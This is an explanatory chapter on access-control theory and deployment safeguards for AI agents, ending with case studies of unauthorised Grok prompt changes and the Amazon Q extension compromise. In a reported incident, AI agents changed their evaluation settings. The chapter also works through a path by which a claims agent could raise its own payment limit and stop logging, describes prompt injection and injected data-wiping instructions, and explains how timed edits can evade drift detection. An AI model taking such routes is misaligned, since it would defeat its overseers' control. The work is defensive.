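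Lampson's matrix also has rules for changing it. An actor with the "owner" right over a file can give other actors rights to it. An actor can pass on a right it holds only if that right is marked with a copy flag. Lampson included the flag because an untested program could otherwise give away access at will. People have much the same worry about AI agents today.

### The hidden path to the permission file

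The agent can write to the pipeline script. This risk doesn't show in the permission file's column, which gives the agent only read access. The insurer might have granted write access to the script by accident, for instance by keeping the agent's letter templates in the same folder and letting the agent write to the whole folder.

We can find out what the agent can really do by adding the rule that anyone who can write a script can use every right of the actor that runs it. We then apply the rule until it adds no new rights.

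1. At the start, the agent can write only the pipeline script.
2. The deployment pipeline runs that script. The agent therefore gains the pipeline's rights, which are write access to the weights, the system prompt, the permission file and the serving configuration.
3. The permission file sets the agent's own payment limit, so the agent can raise it from £2,000 to £200,000. The serving configuration contains the switch for logging, so the agent can also stop new entries from reaching the log.
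4. Another pass adds nothing. The agent still can't alter old log entries, assuming that none of the tools it could enable in the permission file can edit the log.

The agent starts with write access to one of the six resources and ends with write access to five. The same calculation gives the platform engineer write access to the same five. An engineer can therefore raise the payment limit alone, even if the insurer requires two people to approve any direct edit of the permission file.

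Security researchers call the pipeline in this example a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this as a central problem for agents because the person who wants something done, the model that chooses the action and the software that holds the credentials are often separate. The deputy can also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks an agent that has it to act on its behalf. In a variant, the first agent configures and launches a new agent to do this.

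Agents sometimes change settings that they shouldn't. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), said that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

### Six operations and one question

The calculation above was easy because the set of users and agents was fixed. In practice, people create accounts, agents start other agents, and owners grant rights. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone can determine in advance what access such changes could lead to.

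They broke every change to a matrix down into six primitive operations:

- enter a right into a cell
- delete a right from a cell
- create a subject (an actor, which gets a row and also a column, since others can have rights over it)
- create an object (a resource, which gets only a column)
- destroy a subject
- destroy an object

A command combines these operations. It checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed list of operations. It can't loop, and it can't check that a right is absent. A command that lets an agent start a helper and share a file with it could look like this:

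```
command start_helper(agent, helper, file)
  if read in (agent, file)
  then create subject helper
       enter own into (agent, helper)
       enter read into (helper, file)
end
```

A command *leaks* a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not contain it immediately before. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak of that right. Harrison and colleagues count a leak even if the same command immediately deletes the right again, because an actor can do damage in between. This definition fits the pipeline case, where a few seconds of write access would be enough to replace the permission file.

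Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that safety is undecidable. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every set of commands, starting matrix and right, whether the matrix is safe for that right.

The insurer needs to know only whether "write" can ever enter the cell where the agent's row meets the permission file's column. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this narrower question is undecidable too. They also found that the 1976 paper's attempt to connect the question about a single resource with the general one was faulty.

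Another mistake in the 1976 paper matters more for the claims agent. Most leaks are harmless, since owners are supposed to share files. To find the harmful ones, Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted actors from the matrix before the test. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, object that a trusted actor may still serve as an intermediary. The deployment pipeline is the sort of actor an insurer would trust. If its row is deleted, the analysis misses the hidden path, which still exists in the company. Li and Tripunitara keep trusted actors in the matrix and assume only that these actors never start a change themselves.

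### The proof

The proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to turn any such machine into an access control system:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which puts them in order.
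2. Each symbol that the machine can write becomes a right. If a cell contains X, its subject has the right X over itself.
3. Each state of the machine also becomes a right. The subject under the head has the current state as a right over itself.
4. The last subject has an extra right, "end".
5. Each rule of the machine becomes a command.

Take the rule "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and go to state p". The matching command checks that one subject owns the next, and that the next has q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X, enters Y in their place, and enters p for the subject on the left. On a tape that contains W, X, Y, Z, with the head on the second cell, the rights that each subject has over itself change as follows:

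| | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | X, q | Y | Z, end |
| After | W, p | Y | Y | Z, end |

When the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject and transfers the "end" right to it, so a finite matrix can represent an endless tape.

At most one command can apply at any time, so the access control system has to follow the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

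No one would deliberately assign file permissions this way, but each command in the proof is short and resembles an ordinary administrative rule, such as one letting a user who owns an object and holds a certain right grant another right. Together, the commands can carry out any computation. Harrison and colleagues add that a single fixed set of commands is enough to make the safety question undecidable, because one Turing machine can simulate all the others.

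A particular system can still be safe, and someone may be able to prove it, even though no algorithm can decide safety for every system. Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem with a similar result about grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but designers of programming languages routinely prove that theirs is unambiguous by using restricted kinds of grammar that an algorithm can check.

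### Schemes in which safety is decidable

Access control has restricted kinds as well, and the cost of checking them varies enormously.

| Scheme | Deciding safety |
|---|---|
| Any commands | Undecidable |
| Any commands that never delete or destroy | Undecidable |
| Any commands that never create | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Commands of one operation each | Decidable, NP-complete |
| Graham–Denning (owners grant and revoke) | Cubic time |
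| Take-grant | Linear time |

The second row, from Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, is surprising because a system in which rights only accumulate sounds simple.

Without commands that create subjects or objects, the matrix can take only finitely many forms, so a computer could in principle try them all. The insurer's table has 30 cells and four possible rights per cell, which allows 2^120 forms, or about 10^36. PSPACE-complete means that the memory needed grows manageably with the size of the problem, but no known method keeps the time manageable in every case. Any real computer can hold only a limited number of accounts and files, so its safety is always decidable in theory, but the check may take too long to be practical.

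For commands of one operation each, the problem is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input. Someone who finds a leak can prove it with a short list of commands, but no known method finds such a list quickly in every case. Tripunitara and Li found that the original proof was wrong, though the result stands. The proof ignored deletions because it assumed that removing a right can never help cause a leak. Under the 1976 definition, a leak sometimes requires a deletion. If every cell already contains a right, that right can leak only after somebody deletes it from a cell and enters it again. Single-operation commands are too weak for real use because none of them can both create a file and make its creator the owner, as nearly every operating system does.

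Take-grant is a much more useful scheme. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, published a fast test for it in the same year as the undecidability theorem. The model represents the matrix as a graph, with a point for each actor or resource and labelled arrows for rights. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives its four rules:

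- **Take:** if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new actor or resource and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up its own rights over something.

The hidden path fits this model. The agent can write the script that the pipeline runs, so it has "take" over the pipeline, and the pipeline has "write" over the permission file. Applying the take rule once gives the agent "write" over the permission file.

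Suppose first that everyone cooperates. If the graph contains only actors, one actor can get a right over another exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects it to an actor who already has that right. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because cooperating actors can pass rights either way. A program can check this by following the arrows, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Graphs that also contain files need extra conditions, but the test still takes linear time.

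Snyder also defined theft, in which an actor gets a right without any of its original holders granting it. This is possible if the thief can obtain "take" over a holder of the right. The agent already has "take" over the pipeline, so it can steal write access to the permission file. Snyder counts how many actors must actively participate in a theft, and here only the agent must.

Graham–Denning is an early scheme in which the owner of a resource decides who else may use it, much as on an ordinary office computer. Li and Tripunitara's algorithm checks the scheme's safety in time proportional to the cube of the input's size. They wrote their paper partly to dispel the myth that safety is undecidable in general when owners control access.

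The take-grant and Graham–Denning models both allow unlimited creation of new actors, yet safety is decidable in both, so creation alone doesn't make it undecidable. Undecidability comes from combining unlimited creation with the freedom to write any commands.

### Agents that create sub-agents

This distinction matters for a company whose agents start sub-agents and pass rights to them. If a fixed, restricted set of rules governs every handover, an algorithm may be able to check which agents can end up with a given right, however many sub-agents there are. If each team can write its own handover rules, or if a model writes the code that assigns rights, the general case applies and there may be no method guaranteed to give an answer.

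Recent papers usually propose that delegation should only narrow rights. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would have an agent that delegates part of a task hand over only the strict subset of resources that part requires. Wei and Xiong (2026) prove in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that, under a narrowing rule, no sub-agent at any depth can have a permission that was missing from the original grant. A person issues that grant for a task before the agent starts, and each delegation can only remove permissions or add conditions, so the result follows by induction along the chain. The insurer can therefore learn the worst case by reading the original grant, without exploring any future matrices.

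For example, a grant might allow the agent to read claim 4471, read the matching policy and pay up to £2,000. A sub-agent that drafts the letter receives only the right to read the claim, so it can't pay anyone, whatever a dishonest claimant writes in that claim.

Limits on quantities need more care. If two sub-agents each inherit permission to pay up to £2,000, together they can pay £4,000, although neither has more rights than its parent. Wei and Xiong solve this with a shared ledger that reserves money before each payment. Surapani and colleagues identify two main gaps in the literature: limits on such combined effects, and enforcement while the agent is running.

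Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak the files without breaking either rule. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds a list of forbidden combinations to each grant. Sub-agents inherit the list and can add to it but not remove anything from it. Software outside the model computes the narrower rights at each step and checks every action against what has already happened in the session.

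To test this without relying on the model's judgement, Muruaga's test program inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had already complied with the attack. In all four domains of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. The success rate of manipulation, such as altering records, fell from 90.5% to 12.1% once the system also compared actions with the declared task. Some manipulation still succeeded because an attacker can misuse an action that the task requires. The checks took well under a millisecond, but the agents' success rate at their proper tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

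These results are encouraging, but neither proposal would automatically close the insurer's hidden path. Muruaga assumes that no attacker can alter the policy configuration, but an agent that controls the deployment pipeline might be able to alter it. Wei and Xiong's guarantee covers the actual effects of an action only if someone has listed all of them in advance. For "edit the pipeline script", the list would have to include everything the pipeline could then do. If the insurer lists only "changes one file", the guarantee fails and nothing in the system shows the failure. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that the completeness of this list is their hardest assumption.

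### What Cedar's analysers can prove

Companies can already buy or download tools that prove properties of their access rules. One of the best developed is for Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing rules that permit or forbid requests. Cedar allows a request if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

The analysers translate the rules into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for a case that satisfies a formula or proves that there is none. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes five properties that they can settle:

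- a set of rules denies every request
- a set of rules allows every request
- one set allows everything that another allows
- two sets allow exactly the same requests
- no request gets through both of two sets

More useful checks follow from these. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar rules. The insurer could write a rule that permits only payments above £2,000 by the agent, then check whether any request passes both this rule and the live ones. If none does, the live rules block every such payment. Ordinary testing would cover only the amounts somebody thought to try.

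Such tools catch mistakes that people overlook. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer for a photo-sharing service splits one long rule into three short ones that seem to mean the same. The analyser finds that the new version is stricter, because a rule that blocks access to private photos now also locks out their owners. When Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications, it found possible mistakes in three. The typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

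Torlak proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, that the five analyses neither miss a violation nor raise a false alarm, provided the solver is correct. Zelkova, the AWS tool that checks access rules for its cloud and answers about a billion queries a day, lacks the guarantee against false alarms. The proofs apply only to the Lean version of the Cedar analysers. In production, AWS runs a translation into another programming language and compares it with the Lean version on random inputs every day.

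A result also covers accounts and files that don't exist yet, as long as they fit the types the company has declared, so adding a sub-agent doesn't invalidate it. But it applies only to one fixed set of rules, and Harrison and colleagues asked what happens when the rules change. An analyser would correctly confirm that no rule lets the claims agent write the permission file, but the hidden path would still be there. To find it, the insurer has to know that the pipeline runs the script and think to ask whether the agent may write anything that a more powerful program runs, which the analyser can answer at once.

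### Protecting the matrix itself

The matrix is also a resource, because anyone who can edit the access rules can grant themselves access without a hidden path. The insurer should therefore give the rules their own column and work out who can write to them, directly or through another actor.

The classic standard for software that enforces access rules is the reference monitor, which goes back to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. Every access must pass through the reference monitor, nobody may be able to alter it without authorisation, and it must be small and simple enough for people to check that it works.

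An instruction in the system prompt to ask a human before paying more than £2,000 meets none of the three conditions. The model may ignore the instruction, anyone who can edit the prompt can remove it, and nobody can fully check how a large language model will behave. A small payment service that rejects larger amounts could meet all three if it is the only route to the bank. Many tool providers don't attempt the first condition. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 online servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 41% of the servers did not check who was calling.

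Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, would have prevented the hidden path. It ranks actors and resources by trustworthiness. An actor may not write to anything ranked above it or read anything ranked below it. The claims agent reads letters that anyone can send, and a letter might contain hidden instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent therefore belongs at the same low rank as the letters, while the pipeline and its script belong near the top. Even if nobody notices the hidden instructions, the write rule stops the agent from editing the script, and the read rule stops the pipeline from running a low-ranked script if one reaches it anyway.

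Applied strictly, though, Biba's model would also stop the agent from paying claims, because the payment records rank above it. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model, based on business practice, that avoids this problem. In their model, only approved procedures that check their input may change important data. The agent can submit a payment request, and an approved procedure checks the amount, the policy and the bank details before it writes to the records. Clark and Wilson also require separation of duty: the person who certifies a procedure may not run it, and a sensitive task needs more than one person. The two-person rule for the payment limit, CM-5(4), meets the second requirement, though its value, like that of any change review, depends on how carefully the approver checks the change.

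Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If an agent's access token expires after ten minutes, a thief who copies it has at most ten minutes to use it. But a change made in that time can last for months, so short-lived credentials protect far better against unauthorized reading and payments than against unauthorized edits to rules. Cancelling a right early is hard when agents work for hours and pass tasks along. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a cancellation has to interrupt agents in the middle of a task, because a check at the start would miss any later cancellation.

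Finally, the agent should not be able to change the rules. In Wei and Xiong's design, a separate service signs each grant, and the enforcement software rejects any grant without a valid signature. An agent that reads "you may now pay £200,000" in a letter and believes it still gains no new permission. The insurer could protect the permission file the same way by moving it from the pipeline to a separate store and accepting a new version only if both the head of claims and the security officer have signed it. It should also remove the agent's write access to the pipeline script.

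Then it has to recalculate the effective rights. The agent can no longer write to anything in the table. The platform engineer can still reach the weights, the prompt and the serving configuration through the script, but not the permission file. However, if the serving configuration contains the address of the new store, the engineer can point the service at a fake store with a higher limit. The signature check catches this unless the key for checking signatures is also in the serving configuration, where the engineer can replace it too. The key therefore belongs in the enforcement software, and that software needs a release process that the engineer can't change alone.

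## Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on Musk's social network X. It misbehaved publicly three times in 2025, and each time xAI blamed Grok's instructions. These cases are unusually well documented for failures of this kind, although most of the documentation comes from xAI.

### February, May and July 2025

In February, users of X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt instructing it to ignore all sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. He added that "the system is working as it should".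 Detection did work, because users could read the prompt, but nothing had prevented one employee from changing the live prompt alone.

The second change came on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Users who asked the Grok bot on X about baseball or a photo from a dog show got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a code review process for prompt changes by then, and it admitted that someone had circumvented it. xAI fixed the problem the same day but took nearly two days to explain it, Newsday (2025) reported.

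In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that feeds into the bot restored instructions xAI had retired. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI found the harmful lines through experiments such as removing parts of the instructions and watching how the replies changed. These lines included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which xAI said led it to echo extremist posts.

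The July update seems to have been an ordinary code change with an unintended effect. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that it was unauthorised.

xAI left out a lot. Its statement on the May change did not name the person, quote the new text or explain how the person got around the review. It also didn't mention any consequences for those involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what happened inside the company. For July, the quoted account doesn't explain why retired instructions were still within reach of live code, or whether anyone tested the bot before the update.

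The full effects of the May change are also unclear. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect of the change, because the altered prompt had reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. It adds that xAI had not clarified the connection.

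### Whether xAI kept its promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI kept the first promise only in part. It did publish later prompt changes, including two fixes that Willison (2025), a software developer who follows such releases, described in mid-July. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison also found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July failure, was missing from the history of the published prompts. The public had therefore been unable to review one of the lines that did the damage. Willison called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the public copy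 automatically with every deployment.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed public prompts for several Grok products in November 2025. The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), still describes xAI as regularly releasing its prompts. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, but it dates the last update to December 2025. Either xAI changed none of these prompts for about five months, which would be surprising for products under active development, or it stopped publishing the changes. Even so, xAI and Anthropic were the only companies of the nine in the index to disclose any system prompts for their deployed models.

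Outsiders can hardly check whether xAI has kept its promise of mandatory review. In July 2025, members of both houses of Congress wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had put in place, and requested answers by 11 August (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's company survey for the 2026 index.

The July failure, in which Grok praised Hitler, tested xAI's monitoring. The update went live at 11 p.m. on 7 July and lasted 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. Even if staff noticed them just before noon, the bot ran for about three more hours. The worst replies may have begun late, but the monitoring team was supposed to speed up the response, and three hours was slow for replies this serious.

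### What belongs in a configuration baseline

To tell whether a prompt is the approved one, a company needs a configuration baseline: the approved, recorded set of settings and files against which it compares the running system. For an AI service, the baseline should cover everything that shapes the output and stays the same from one conversation to the next:

- the exact model version, with hashes of the weights if the company has them
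- every piece of the system prompt, and the code that assembles the pieces
- the tools the model can use, with their permissions and their descriptions, which the model reads much like instructions
- the filters, the logging settings and settings such as how random the output is
- any switches that give some users a different version
- the deployment scripts

Customers' messages and retrieved documents change constantly, so the baseline records only the rules for including them.

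Companies easily forget the code that assembles the prompt. Suppose the claims agent's prompt consists of a file with rules and a file on tone, which a script joins together. The baseline might look like this, again with invented hashes:

| Item | Approved hash |
|---|---|
| Rules file | 5c1e |
| Tone file | a940 |
| Assembly script | 77b3 |
| Tool-permission file | 0d6f |
| Serving configuration | e218 |
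| Complete assembled prompt, with "[claim]" in place of the customer's text | 9bf4 |

Now suppose an engineer updates the assembly script, and the new version also pulls in an old tone file that the insurer retired last year. The engineer has permission, a reviewer approves the script, and its new hash goes into the baseline. The rules file and the current tone file still match. The problem is visible only in the last row, where the assembled prompt no longer hashes to 9bf4 even though nobody proposed changing it. xAI's account of the July incident is similar to this case.

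### From an approved version to a running one

A baseline prevents unauthorised changes only if the deployment software enforces it. For the insurer, this could work as follows:

1. Someone proposes a change. A second person reviews the differences, including those in the assembled prompt.
2. A build service collects the approved files, computes their hashes and writes them into a list called a manifest, along with a version number.
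3. A signing service checks that the approval exists and signs the manifest. Engineers can't use the signing key directly.
4. Before starting the new version, each server verifies the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes every hash, and looks for missing or additional files. If anything is wrong, it refuses the new version and keeps running the old one.

The fourth step enforces the review. Without it, the review is only a company rule that anyone who can write to the server can ignore.

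An old version's signature remains valid after the company retires that version. An attacker could therefore reinstall last year's prompt, or an outdated model with a known weakness, and every hash would match. To prevent this, the servers also need a current list of permitted versions. The list needs a signature and an expiry date, because otherwise the attacker could bring back an old list too.

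### Model signing, in-toto and SLSA

Standard tools now exist for much of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for signing AI models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signature covers a manifest of all the model's files. NVIDIA, which signs its own models this way, explains that users can verify the weights, configuration files and tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model processes) as a unit. This prevents someone from combining genuine weights with an altered configuration file. The protection is particularly useful because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a model is usually not the one that deploys it.

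The software verifies a model by checking the signature and then recomputing the hashes, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* include both the expected identity and the login provider that vouches for it.

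Some options weaken the check. One, described in Sigstore's *Releases*, ignores files that are in the model's folder but missing from the manifest. This is convenient if someone has left notes in the folder, but the check could then miss an added file that the serving software loads automatically.

A signed manifest identifies the files and the signer. Build provenance also records the source, build service and instructions that produced the files. Two frameworks cover build provenance.

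In-toto covers the whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of its input and output files, and a checker compares the output of each step with the input of the next. If someone edits the insurer's prompt between review and build, the build's input hash won't match the review's output hash. OpenSSF's model signatures use in-toto's format for signed statements.

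SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far people can trust the provenance. At the first build level, provenance only has to exist, so anyone might have forged it. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building. A separate track grades how changes get into the source, and its highest level requires review by two people.

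None of this covers what a model writes. Sharif notes in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore signs model files at rest but not outputs. A customer who receives a letter from the claims agent can't use a signature on the weights to check whether that model wrote it.

### Drift detection and rollback

Files can also change after deployment. Drift is any difference between the running system and its baseline, and a drift detector checks for it by periodically recomputing the hashes and reading the live settings. It should read the settings from the running process, because a program may still be using a prompt it loaded hours ago without rereading the file on disk.

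The interval matters a lot. With a check every ten minutes, a lasting change made at a random time goes unnoticed for five minutes on average and ten at most. But if someone changes the prompt for three minutes and then restores it, the chance of detection is only 30%, or zero if that person knows the timetable. A detector that also reacts to every write closes most of this gap. It should run on a separate machine under a different administrator, since an intruder who controls the server can make it report the old hashes. (Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine started, is meant to help with this.)

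Some drift is legitimate, such as when engineers test variants on a few users or make urgent repairs. If the baseline doesn't list these changes, the detector raises so many false alarms that people stop reading them.

Rollback means returning to the last good version. The company keeps each earlier version complete, including the model it ran with, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. It should save a copy of the faulty version for investigators before switching all servers back at once. If the good version is no longer on the list of permitted versions, someone has to approve it again.

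Rollback restores only the configuration. It couldn't make people forget Grok's posts.

### Which step would have stopped each Grok change

Which safeguard would have stopped the May change, if any, depends on how the person got around the review. If the person edited the live prompt directly, servers that refuse unsigned files would have stopped it. If the person could approve changes alone, the signature would have been valid, and only a strict rule requiring a second approver would have helped. If a colleague approved the change without reading it, neither measure would have worked.

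| Step | February edit | May edit | July update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approval, enforced by software | Probably stops it | Stops it unless the approver is careless or complicit | Little effect, unless the reviewer sees the assembled prompt |
| Refusing unsigned files | Stops it if the employee can't sign alone | Stops a direct edit of the live prompt | No effect, since the update was legitimate |
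| Drift detection | Reveals it, unless the edit also updates the baseline | Reveals a direct edit within minutes | Reveals it only if the baseline covers the assembled prompt |
| Test questions before release | Reveal it if one concerns Musk or Trump | Very likely reveal it | Likely reveal it, if some test posts are extremist |
| Quick rollback | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Could have cut the 16 hours considerably |

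Test questions work well for detecting unauthorised changes because they reveal how the system behaves rather than where its files came from. In May, Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball, so a few everyday questions would probably have exposed the change. But tests help only if every change has to pass them, and whoever circumvented the review in May might have skipped the tests too.

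### The Amazon Q extension

A case from July 2025, the same month as Grok's third failure, shows a limit of signing. Many programmers use Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from AWS, through an extension to their code editor. That month, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension containing an attacker's instructions to the assistant to return the user's computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources.

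The attacker first proposed a change to AWS's public source code, which anyone can do. AWS's build service automatically ran code from such proposals, and the code in this one could read the build machine's memory, including the access token for the code repository. AWS (2025) describes this technique in a security bulletin and confirms that an attacker used it. The token gave both read and write access, so the attacker used it to add the malicious code to the repository. The release process then included the code automatically, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

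Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running and that it changed nothing on customers' systems. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reports that the prompt could still be seen running on customers' machines. It also quotes cloud expert Corey Quinn, who doubts that AWS could know the outcome, because the prompt instructed the assistant to log its deletions only in a file on the customer's computer.

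A signature on version 1.84.0 would have been valid, because a signature proves where a change came from, not that anyone wanted it. The version's provenance would have correctly listed the official repository and build service, and a customer's drift detector would have found that the installed extension matched the official release.

Controls earlier in the process could have helped. AWS now advises customers to revoke write permissions for build credentials unless absolutely necessary, and not to automatically build code changes proposed by strangers. Matt Moore of the security firm Chainguard told The Stack that protected branches, mandatory signed changes or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack. Branch protection is the most direct of these, provided it also applies to automated accounts. Otherwise, requiring two people to approve every release gives little protection,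 because an automated account's token could still add code after their review.

Recovery was also harder than for Grok because the software was on customers' computers. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0, but customers had to install the update themselves. AWS also published the hash of the bad version, which customers can use to find and remove any remaining copies.

### Two-person approval

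Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker gains control of the head of claims' account, and the same chance for the security officer's. If the insurer requires both to approve a new payment limit, the attacker needs both accounts. The chance of that seems to be

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

This calculation is correct only if the two failures are independent. Otherwise, the joint chance is the chance that the first account is compromised multiplied by the chance that the second is compromised given that the first has been. If both people log in through the same system, and there is a 0.5% chance that someone breaks into it and gets every account, the joint chance is at least 0.5%. The second approver then at most halves the risk, instead of dividing it by a hundred.

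Careless review has a similar effect. If an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling the first account, and the second person approves one harmful change in five without reading it, the chance of success is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. That is still twenty times the figure above.

The number of people who can approve a change also matters. Many companies accept approval from any two members of a team. If a team has twenty engineers, each with an independent 1% risk of having their account compromised, the chance that at least two accounts are compromised is about 1.7%. That is much lower than the 18% chance that at least one is compromised, but higher than the 1% risk of relying on a single named person.

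The insurer can make the approvers' failures more independent by choosing two who report to different managers and giving each a separate hardware key. Each approver should also read the assembled prompt on their own machine, since a compromised review page could show both of them the same harmless text. Two copies of the same AI model are a poor choice of approvers because a hidden instruction that works on one will probably work on the other.

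### Emergency access

Strict approval rules delay urgent fixes when, for example, a bot is posting hate speech at 3 a.m. and the second approver is asleep. Most companies therefore keep an emergency route, often called break-glass access, that lets one person skip the normal process. This route is also an obvious way to avoid review.

A good solution is to limit what the route can do. One person should be able to switch the service off or return to the last approved version, because neither introduces new text. Writing a new prompt should still require two people, even at night. If xAI had worked this way, one member of the monitoring team could have stopped the bot on the morning of 8 July and left the search for the harmful lines until later. The power to switch the service off can also be abused, and an insurer whose agent is down can't pay claims, but people notice an outage at once and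 can reverse it.

Sometimes the last approved version of the prompt is the problem, and only new text will fix it. The company can keep an emergency account for this, which works for an hour, alerts several people as soon as someone uses it, and logs every action to a machine its user can't reach. Any change made through the account should expire automatically unless two people approve it the next day. The company should also count how often staff use the account. If they use it every week, the normal process is too slow and they are routinely bypassing it.

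### Why a published prompt doesn't prove what is running

Publishing system prompts helps people find harmful instructions, but no technical mechanism ensures that the prompt on xAI's GitHub page matches the one its servers send to the model. In July 2025 the two evidently differed. Automatic publication would prevent forgotten updates but not deliberate deception, because xAI controls both the servers and the publishing software.

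In February, users had read the prompt through Grok itself. This gives more direct evidence of the prompt in use, but a model can misquote its instructions, and the prompt can include instructions to hide parts of it. Different users may also get different versions.

Even a complete and current published prompt doesn't reveal changes made to a chatbot's behaviour by other means. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although according to xAI the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other methods, such as further training of the model. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's published prompts also have gaps, since they omit the descriptions of Claude's tools and don't apply to customers who use the model through its programming interface.

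Regulators may be able to see more than the public. xAI has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits companies to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The AI Office receives these reports and can compare them with what it finds in an inspection. But a report describes the prompt on a particular date, and the February edit shows how easily a prompt can be changed.

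## Cloud audit logs at Microsoft and Amazon

A company that rents an AI service from a cloud provider usually gets the audit log from the same provider. This makes the log harder for the company's own staff to alter, but the company relies on the provider to record the right events. Microsoft failed to record the right events for its AI assistant, Copilot. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, documents in detail how it protects logs, and also which AI events it records only if customers ask.

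### The file names missing from Copilot's log

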